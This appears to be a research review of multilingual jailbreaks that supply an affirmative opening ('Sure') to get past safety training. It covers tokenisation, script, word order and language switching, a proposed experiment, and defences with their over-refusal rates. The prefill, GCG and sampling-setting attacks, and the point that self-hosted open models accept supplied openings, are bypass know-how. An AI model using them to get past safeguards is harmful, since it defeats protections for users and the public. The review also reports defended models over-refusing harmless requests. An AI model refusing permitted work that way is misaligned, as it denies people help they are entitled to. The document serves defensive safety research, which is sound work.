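The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) compared the number of tokens needed for the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. GPT-4's tokeniser used 15 times as many tokens for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English. It split one Shan word for "you" into nine tokens but used only one for the English word.

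Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, used translated news to repeat the comparison for the tokenisers of newer models. The table gives token counts relative to English, alongside the GPT-4 figures from Petrov and colleagues.

| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | Newer OpenAI models | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
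| Chinese | 1.91 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | – | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | – | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Part of the gap comes from the scripts themselves. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's tokeniser needed up to five times as many tokens for languages such as Telugu and Georgian as for languages in Latin script. Large differences remained when they trained new tokenisers on the same content in many scripts. Using single bytes as tokens doesn't remove the gap, and *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) gives byte-level ratios of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan.

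Text in the same script can need different numbers of tokens in different models. Relative to English, Hindi needs more than three times as many tokens in Qwen3 as in Gemma 3. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, so an average token covers nearly three characters. A claim that openings work differently "in Hindi script" could therefore be true of one model but not another.

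Tokenisation may affect safety because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. In English, five tokens are roughly enough for "I cannot help with that". In Khmer, with Llama 3's tokeniser, five tokens hold on average less text than one English token. Shah and colleagues hypothesise, but do not test, that breaking words into many tokens makes it harder for models to apply refusal training in that language.

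If the protection against unsafe answers covers a fixed number of tokens at the start of a response, a supplied opening with the same meaning should be more effective in a language whose text is split into more tokens, because it takes the model further past the protected ones. If the openings have the same number of tokens instead, the one in that language should be less effective because it conveys less meaning.

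The depth of safety training may instead depend on the meaning of the text. The Hindi words for "yes" (हाँ) and "no" (नहीं) begin with the same two bytes, and so do the Japanese words はい and いいえ. If a tokeniser split these words into single bytes, "yes" and "no" would first differ at the third token. Training could then teach the model to choose between them at that token, and the protection would cover as many words as in English.

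The refusal-affirmation gap would also not work as a measure in this case, because the same first token would be on both the refusing and the affirming list. Current tokenisers probably keep such common words whole or nearly whole, so the problem is more likely in languages they cover poorly.

The evidence on token counts and safety is weak. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many more tokens each translated request took than its English original. They compared this with how much less safe models were on that request than expected, and found a correlation of only 0.011. However, their measure first removes each language's average effect, so it would miss a tokeniser that made models less safe across a whole language. They also counted tokens with OpenAI's software for all five model families, and they studied requests rather than openings.

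*IndicSafe* (2026) rules out script coverage as the source of safety differences among 12 languages, because two multilingual tokenisers could represent every word in a sample of 5,000 prompts. But a tokeniser can represent a word and still split it into many pieces. The tokenisers also came from IndicBERT and XLM-R, not from the chat models being tested.

Even a clear link between token counts and unsafe answers would be hard to interpret. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, and 24 of these results were statistically significant. Languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training data, which could cause much of the decline.

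Token count may also change how often a model writes an affirmative opening on its own. According to *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), a model gives a string a lower probability when the tokeniser splits it into more pieces, other things being equal. A model would then be less likely to open with either "certainly" or an apology when the tokeniser splits that opening into many pieces.

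Script could also matter apart from token count. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) studied small models and the units in them that respond to particular languages. Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activated largely separate sets of these units, and the set for the Latin version didn't resemble the one for English either. The Hindi word for "yes" might therefore lack some of its associations when written as "haan" instead of हाँ.

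### What "yes" commits a speaker to

A translated "yes" isn't always used the way the English word is. In about half the world's languages, speakers typically answer a yes-or-no question by repeating its verb. In Irish, the answer to "Do you understand?" is *Tuigim*, "I understand". A Finnish speaker asked "Are you coming from town?" can reply *Tulemme*, "We are coming".

An answer that repeats the question's verb agrees and also names the act. It might have more effect than "yes", because in prefill experiments, openings that named the harmful request were much more effective than generic offers to help. This is conjecture, and it applies only to requests phrased as yes-or-no questions. Many test requests are commands, and even in Irish a model might reply to a command with a fixed word for "certainly".

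The Japanese word *hai* can commit a speaker to less than "yes" does. Listeners often say it to show that they are paying attention, and foreigners often mistake this for agreement. "Okay" is similarly ambiguous in English, since it can accept a request or introduce thinking aloud. If models had learned to use *hai* to signal attention, it would have less effect as an opening than "Sure". But people use *hai* this way mostly in speech. In writing, a reply that opens with *hai* may nearly always be accepting a request, in which case its effect would not be weaker.

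Languages also differ in how they answer negative questions. If someone asks in Japanese, "You aren't coming?", answering *hai* usually means "Right, I'm not coming." French and German each have a separate word for contradicting a negative question (*si* and *doch*). English once had four words for yes and no, one pair for positive questions and another for negative ones.

Japanese negative questions offer a good test of whether an opening word affects a model's answer through its meaning or only through the text that usually accompanies it. After "You aren't going to explain this?", *hai* ("yes") confirms that the person answering won't explain, so it should make harmful help less likely. If it made harmful help more likely, as it might after an ordinary request, the model would be treating *hai* as a general signal of compliance. The test questions need careful wording because polite Japanese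 requests are often negative too, as in "Won't you explain this?", and *hai* then accepts the request.

### Where a refusal puts "cannot"

An English refusal can be clear by the second word, as in "I cannot". In Japanese, the verb comes last and its ending marks negation, so the sentences for "I will answer that question" and "I can't answer that question" can be identical until the end. Hindi also puts the verb last, with "not" usually just before it. Irish, by contrast, puts a negative particle before the verb at the start of the sentence, as in *Ní thuigim*, "I don't understand".

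A model that refuses in Japanese might first write several tokens that could begin either a refusal or an offer to help. If so, the predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model should differ most at a later position in Japanese than in English.

Verb-final word order could make a supplied opening less effective at preventing a refusal. An English opening that stops mid-sentence is hard to complete as a refusal, but a Japanese sentence that has already named the harmful request can still end with "cannot". A Japanese opening that names the request but stops before the final verb should therefore be less effective than its English translation.

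No published experiment seems to have tested whether word order changes the effect of an opening, so the idea remains conjecture. One reason to doubt it is that a refusal in any of these languages can start with an apology. A model that nearly always starts that way would signal its refusal as early in Japanese as in English, and the position of the verb would matter only after someone had supplied a different opening. Counting how many of a model's own refusals begin with an apology in each language would show how much word order could matter.

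### Openings that switch the language

An English "Sure" after a Hindi request expresses assent, and it may also switch the answer to English. Researchers call an unintended switch like this language confusion. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much the switch depends on the first token in the wrong language. In answers where Llama3-8B had switched language, they replaced that token with the one a multilingual version of the model would have written, then let the original model continue.

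| Language of the prompt | Wholly in the right language, original answers | After replacing one token |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8.0% | 37.0% |
| Russian | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Arabic | 33.0% | 71.0% |
| Average of 15 languages | 36.5% | 68.9% |

This is strong evidence that a single token can determine the language of the text after it. But the replaced token wasn't always the first in the answer, and many answers still contained English afterwards.

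The team also examined which words each layer of the model favoured. The early and middle layers mostly favoured English words, even when the answer was in another language, and words in the right language became dominant only in the last few layers. When that change failed, the model switched to English. In such a model, one English word may be enough to cause the switch.

Other models also seem close to switching languages at certain points. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found that Command R tended to switch from Chinese to English where many next tokens had similar probabilities, so chance could select an English one. Chance explains less in Qwen3-8B, where *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that the wrong-language token was the model's first choice at such points 57% of the time, though a token in the right language was among the top three 99%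 of the time.

Tam and colleagues showed that opening words can also set the language a model reasons in, but models that reasoned in English still usually answered in the language of the prompt. An English "Okay" at the start of the reasoning may therefore not change the language of the answer, while an English "Sure" at the start of the answer itself is more likely to do so.

A switch to English could make an answer safer or less safe. Models usually have more safety training in English, which should lead to more refusals, but they also write better in English, which makes any harmful help more usable. Mondal and colleagues found that small and medium-sized open models gave unsafe answers to Punjabi prompts more often when told to answer in English. Nawal and colleagues found the opposite in four commercial models. They gave each model an English request and a translated web page, and required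 the answer either in English or in the language of the page. The answers were harmful in 50.3% of cases in English and 57.4% in the page's language, with most of the difference in Chinese and Hindi.

Differences in language ability could reconcile these results. Of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the Punjabi prompts, 3.4% were explicit refusals and 24.6% gave harmful content that was too incomplete to count as unsafe, compared with 8.2% in Hindi. The model could complete some of these Punjabi answers if it wrote in English. Nawal and colleagues found a similar weakness in small open models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the safe answers they audited, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were unusable or cited difficulties with the language. The commercial models write better Chinese and Hindi, so English gives them less of an advantage.

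The 7-point difference in the commercial models may have other causes. The fetched pages contained harmful instructions, and a model that answers in the page's language can copy them without translating. The judge also agreed with native speakers less often in Chinese (81%) and Hindi (78%) than in English (85%).

If the model's ability in each language matters most, an English opening should raise the unsafe rate in languages the model writes badly and lower it in those it writes well. This is also conjecture, because both studies changed the language with an instruction instead of an opening. If switching to English matters more than expressing agreement, a neutral English word should affect the unsafe rate about as much as "Sure" does. If the neutral word changed the language of the answer but not its safety, switching would not be the explanation.

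### An experiment that could separate these explanations

An experiment could independently vary the request's language, the opening's language and the opening's meaning. Nawal and colleagues similarly separated the languages of request, page and answer. Using English, Hindi and Japanese for both requests and openings would give nine language pairs. Each pair would need three openings, one expressing agreement, one expressing acknowledgment without agreement, and one expressing refusal. Adding three conditions without an opening would bring the total to 30. With 200 harmful requests and ten answers per request in each condition, the experiment would produce 60,000 answers per model.

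For requests and openings in the same language L, the effect of assent is

E(L) = P(unsafe | assent in L) − P(unsafe | neutral opening in L)

The neutral opening controls for the effect of supplying any text. The main question is whether E(Hindi) differs from E(English). Researchers should compare odds as well as percentages. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both 9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4.

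When one language needs more tokens than another to express the same content, a pair of openings cannot match in both token count and content. With Llama 3's tokeniser, the Hindi translation of a five-token English opening would take about 13 tokens on average, and a five-token Hindi opening would convey less than half as much. The experiment therefore needs one set of openings matched for token count and another matched for meaning and length of text.

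An opening acts through more than its first token. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports an experiment on a small model, using a window that covered the opening and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening the model's signal for harm over the first half of this window restored refusal in 42% of answers, as much as strengthening it over the whole window. Strengthening it at a single token restored refusal in 9%. A window with the same number of tokens covers less text in Hindi.

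With an open model, researchers can also keep the text the same and change only its tokens, by supplying "Sure" as one token or as shorter tokens that spell the same word. Models rarely see such splits in training, so any change in the unsafe rate could come from the split being unfamiliar. Treating Hindi and English words in the same way would help control for this.

Comparisons within the experiment would isolate the explanations:

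| Comparison | What stays the same | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| A common and a rare word of assent | Language, meaning, token count | Training associations |
| One word with its usual tokens or split into more | Text and meaning | Token count |
| Hindi assent in Hindi script and in Latin letters | Language and meaning | Script |
| *Hai* after a request and after "You aren't going to explain this?" | The opening | Meaning of "yes" |
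| Japanese openings that stop before or after the final verb | Language and topic | Word order |
| A neutral opening in English and in the request's language | Request and meaning | Language switching |

Researchers could best compare common and rare words in a model such as Olmo, whose training text is public, because they could count how often each word comes before help or refusal. Stopping a Japanese opening before its verb also removes the agreement to help that the verb expresses, so the word-order comparison needs a matching pair in English.

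The researchers would also need to check that the model understands each request. They could ask it to explain each request in a separate conversation, and run the main analysis on those it explains correctly in all three languages. They should report the other requests too, since leaving them out could remove the hardest cases from some languages.

A model could pass this check and still not act on what it has understood. *Script Gap* (2025) tested models on health messages in Indian languages, some of them written in Latin letters. In their reasoning, the models described the symptoms in the Latin-script messages correctly, but they judged urgency less reliably than for messages in the native script. Native speakers should therefore sort the answers into unsafe answers, refusals and failures to answer the question. They should also record the language of each answer, and they should not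 see the supplied opening.

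## Defences against unsafe openings

A defence can make a model less likely to begin by agreeing to an unsafe request, make the rest of the answer safer after such an opening, or stop users from writing the opening for the model. Developers can apply these defences in the model's training, in the software that picks its tokens, or in the service through which people use it. Research on training models to recover from an unsafe opening has mainly used English, while research on multilingual safety training has mostly tested requests without an opening written by the user.

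### Training on answers that start badly

Shallow safety alignment gives a model little training in stopping once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to do this using 256 "safety recovery examples", each made of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

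These examples read oddly because the text breaks off in the middle of a harmful step and switches to a refusal without any transition. Developers have to create them because ordinary training data rarely contains such text.

To keep the model useful, the team mixed in ordinary instructions x′ with the original model's own answers y′. The training loss is

0.2 · E[−ln p(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + 0.8 · E[−ln p(y′ | x′)]

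where E stands for the average over examples. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer before and after this training.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
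| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The supplied text was the start of a harmful answer, which makes this a harder test than supplying only "Sure". But the text was at most 40 tokens long, and the training covered up to 100, so the results don't show that the model can recover from openings longer than those it was trained on.

The last row comes closest to testing openings that the model writes itself. The attacker supplies no text and only varies the sampling settings until an unlikely opening appears. Recovery training helped a great deal against this attack too, although the ordinary refusals in the training data may account for part of the gain. GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the request, remained fairly effective.

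The defence seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, AlpacaEval isn't designed to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

### Recovering from unfamiliar openings

A model trained on a few fixed openings might learn to refuse only after those openings. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used a pool of 86 affirmative openings. At each training step, they paired every harmful request with a randomly chosen opening and trained the model to follow it with a refusal. This training is part of a larger method meant mainly to stop people from removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.

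The team tested the models with openings that were not in the pool. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it complied. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average score after a supplied opening was 0.34 without the defence and 0.04 with it.

Other parts of the method also contribute, so a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B better isolates the effect of the openings. The undefended model scored 0.101. Training with everything except the affirmative openings lowered the score to 0.062, and adding them lowered it to 0.022. Adding the openings also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.9% to 6.7%, a small rise that is the most direct estimate of how much recovery training increases over-refusal.

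The full method makes some models refuse more harmless requests. Phi-4 had the highest rate, at 21.7%, while no undefended model refused more than about 10%. A rival defence called LAT had an unsafe rate of almost zero after supplied openings, but with it Llama-3.2-1B refused about 87% of harmless requests. A low unsafe rate is therefore hard to interpret without also testing harmless requests.

Training on harmful openings doesn't guarantee recovery either. ART, another defence that Brugere and colleagues compared, includes such training, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.302 with it, three times its score with no defence. When the team added their own opening term to a defence called ReFAT, the score fell from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still worse than with no defence.

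The test openings were worded differently from those in the training pool but had a similar style. One kind was a phrase of acceptance followed by a colon and a line break, and the other turned the request into a heading. The training pool already contained headings and phrases that lead into numbered steps. Openings that claim authority or switch languages partway through would be a harder test.

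The pool also seems to be English. The paper describes it as varied in register and format without mentioning language, and the six openings it prints are all English. The team translated harmful requests into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but then translated them back to get new English wordings.

Recovery might still carry over to other languages, since models use many of the same internal mechanisms for refusal across languages. Researchers could test this by training a model to recover from English openings only, then giving it Hindi or Swahili openings after requests in those languages. Comparing it with a model trained on openings in all three languages would show how much the English-only training had missed.

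### Protecting the first tokens during later training

A company that lets customers train its model further can lose the safety training in a few steps, mostly through changes to the first tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that resists those changes. It multiplies the usual training signal at position t by a weight:

weight = 2σ( β_t · ln( p_original / p_new ) )

Here p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to the example's next token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight starts at 1 because the two models are identical at first, and it shrinks as training makes the token more likely. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. The team set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

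If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the weight is 0.48 when the token is first in the answer, 0.02 when it is second to fifth, and 0.89 when it comes later. The model can therefore hardly learn a new way to begin an answer, though it can still learn what to write after the first five tokens.

One of the tests directly targeted affirmative openings, using training examples that taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing. Ordinary training on these examples raised the unsafe rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 79.5%, while the constrained objective raised it to only 8.1%. When the examples were 100 harmful answers, the rate was 88.9% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the constrained objective. The constrained objective also made harmless training safer. Teaching the model to summarise conversations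 raised its unsafe rate to 23.4% with the ordinary objective and 3.2% with the constrained one, and the model trained with the constrained objective wrote summaries that were almost as good.

Llama reached 37.4% accuracy in mathematics with the constraint and 41.7% without it, while Gemma lost no accuracy. The constraint protects a model only if its owner controls the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any training objective.

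A five-token window also suits English better than languages such as Khmer, where five tokens cover far less text. A multilingual version would probably have to set the window by the length of a typical refusal in each language.

### Raising the probability of a refusal

The software that picks each token can favour refusals without changing the model's weights. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeCoDe, a method of this kind for models that take both images and text. A separate judge model reads the request, the image and a caption, and classifies helping as safe or unsafe. For roughly the first five tokens of the answer, the software adds a fixed amount to the logits of listed refusal tokens if the verdict is "unsafe", and subtracts a fixed amount if it is "safe".

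Adding λ to a refusing token's logit multiplies its odds against any unlisted token by e^λ. If a model's refusal-affirmation gap is −2, the top affirming token is about seven times as likely as the top refusing one. Adding 5 to the refusing token's logit changes the gap to 3, which makes that token about 20 times as likely as the affirming one. The method can therefore prevent many spontaneous affirmative openings if the judge is right.

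SafeCoDe also compares the model's logits for the real image with those for a noisy copy, to give more weight to tokens that depend on the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this step alone raised correct responses to dangerous scenes from 14.5% to 29.1% when the model acted as an assistant in a physical environment, but only from 7.3% to 9.5% in ordinary chat. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. Liu and colleagues report that SafeCoDe with the judge added had the best balance between missed dangers and needless refusals in all four models they tested. A competing method, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, helped the models catch more dangers but made them refuse many more harmless requests.

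Any method of this kind needs a list of refusing tokens, such as the paper's example, "I'm sorry, but". An English list would do little for a model that refuses in Hindi, or it might push the model into refusing in English. A translated list could also fail if "yes" and "no" began with the same token, as they might in Hindi, because raising that token's logit would make both words more likely.

An English list might be enough for some models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b with harmful requests in 12 European languages and found that it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

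The judge could be a bigger problem than the list. If it failed to recognise harm in a Yoruba request, the software would lower the logits of refusal tokens and could make the model less safe than it would be with no defence. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the extra software.

### Services that reject supplied openings

The simplest defence against a supplied opening is to reject the request that contains it. Anthropic's newer models do this, according to the company's own documentation. The evidence for other companies is second-hand. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reports that OpenAI's interface also rejects such requests, as does AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the report explained that supplied openings were useful to programmers but too effective at getting around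 the company's safety training.

This check needs no knowledge of any language, unlike a list of refusing tokens. The software looks only at who the last message is attributed to, so it blocks a Telugu "certainly" as reliably as an English "Sure". It causes no refusals by itself, but it removes a tool with many routine uses. Anthropic points programmers to structured outputs and system instructions instead.

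Supplied openings are blocked by the service that runs a model, rather than by the model itself. According to Do, GPT-4o accepted them through Microsoft's Azure, although OpenAI's own interface did not allow them. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini and rejected them for Claude Opus. Bedrock rejected them for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, but anyone can download those two models and run them elsewhere. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three popular programs for running downloaded models, do not check the order of messages by default. The owner of a server could add the check, but an attacker who runs the model on their own machine has no reason to.

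Blocking supplied openings also does not stop the model from writing "Yes" itself, so the unsafe rate in ordinary use stays the same. An attacker can still word a request to make the model more likely to open by agreeing. For those cases, a service needs safety training or an output guard, such as HaloGuard 2.0, that checks the answer as the model writes it.

### Safety training in many languages

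A developer can directly strengthen a model's refusals in the languages where they are weak. The main experiments in three recent studies do this and measure how the model answers harmful requests, but they don't supply the opening words of the answer. They can show that a model refuses more often in Swahili or Slovenian, but not whether it would still refuse after its answer has begun with the equivalent of "Sure" in those languages.

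Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on MSafeTemp, using harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages built from another 2,000 English prompts. The models first learned to imitate refusals and helpful answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed, using pairs of answers that the fine-tuned models had written. The table gives results, as percentages, on the HarmBench requests in 60 languages. The last three columns show how often each model refused the harmless counterparts.

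| Assistant model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, SFT | Unsafe, SFT and DPO | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, SFT | Harmless refused, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

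Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many requests labelled harmless as before, though some of those labels were probably wrong. On OR-Bench, a separate set of supposedly harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. A judge model classified around 20% of those requests as harmful, so many of the new refusals could be correct. The clearest drawback was in mathematics, where all four models' scores fell by between 7 and 16 percentage points on a standard test.

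The gains were similar in languages that the training data covered and languages that it didn't. Developers may therefore not need examples in every language, which matters because good safety data is scarce in most languages.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, train a model without example answers, using two copies of it. The "teacher" receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The "student" receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to respond to the Bengali request alone as it already does when it also has the English version.

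The method gives extra weight to tokens that the teacher model gives a high probability and the student model gives a low one. If the teacher gives a refusing token a probability of 1, the weight before scaling is 0.9 when the student gives that token 0.1, and 0.1 when the student gives it 0.9. This concentrates training on the words that determine whether the model refuses, which are often the first ones.

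The team trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. On the MultiJail benchmark, the average failure rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, and its rate in Swahili, which was not in the training data, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics held steady or rose, but these tests don't measure over-refusal.

After one version of the training, Qwen3-8B still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, giving unusable answers to 57.1% and unsafe answers to 6.7%. The model had learned to reason safely in English but still could not write proper Swahili.

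In one version of the method, the student writes the practice answers, which could also teach it to recover from spontaneous openings. When the student opens with assent, it is trained to match the teacher's predictions after that opening. In the other version, the teacher writes the answers. Training on the student's own answers worked clearly better in two of the four models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the failure rate was 2.5%, compared with 8.9% when the teacher wrote the answers. The two versions did about equally well in the other two models. Recovery is only one possible reason for the difference, and the teacher's predictions are a poor guide to it, since the teacher is the same model and may also continue to comply after opening with assent.

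### Transfer between related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues studied how refusal training in one language affects others. They started with Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour had already been removed, and used DPO to teach them to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across all 12 languages.

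| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The paper concludes that training on English alone is not enough. After English-only training, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. But the full dataset was also twelve times as large as the English part, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of data. Repeating the comparison with the same number of examples in each condition would show whether it does.

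The smaller model did slightly better with English alone than with all 12 languages, but with English alone it often stopped answering in the language of the request. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model's low unsafe rate therefore partly reflects answers in the wrong language, which may be safe but are a poor result for the user.

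The team also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, and reports that safety transfers better between related languages. Some pairs fit this well. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of Portuguese requests after training on Spanish, and to 2.1% of Spanish requests after training on Portuguese. It gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of Polish requests after training on Czech, compared with 33% after training on Latvian.

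For other pairs, closer relatedness did not mean better transfer. French and Italian are close relatives, yet training in French left 13.4% of Italian answers unsafe and only 2.3% of Polish ones. Lithuanian and Latvian are closer to each other than to any of the other ten languages, but transfer between them was weak, with 13.8% and 18.0% of answers unsafe. Training in English, French or German made the model safer in Polish than training in Polish did. The model's existing proficiency in the training language seems to matter at least as much as how closely the two languages are related.

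Every training request in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so over-refusal is a risk. The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, but a model can do well on such a test and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.
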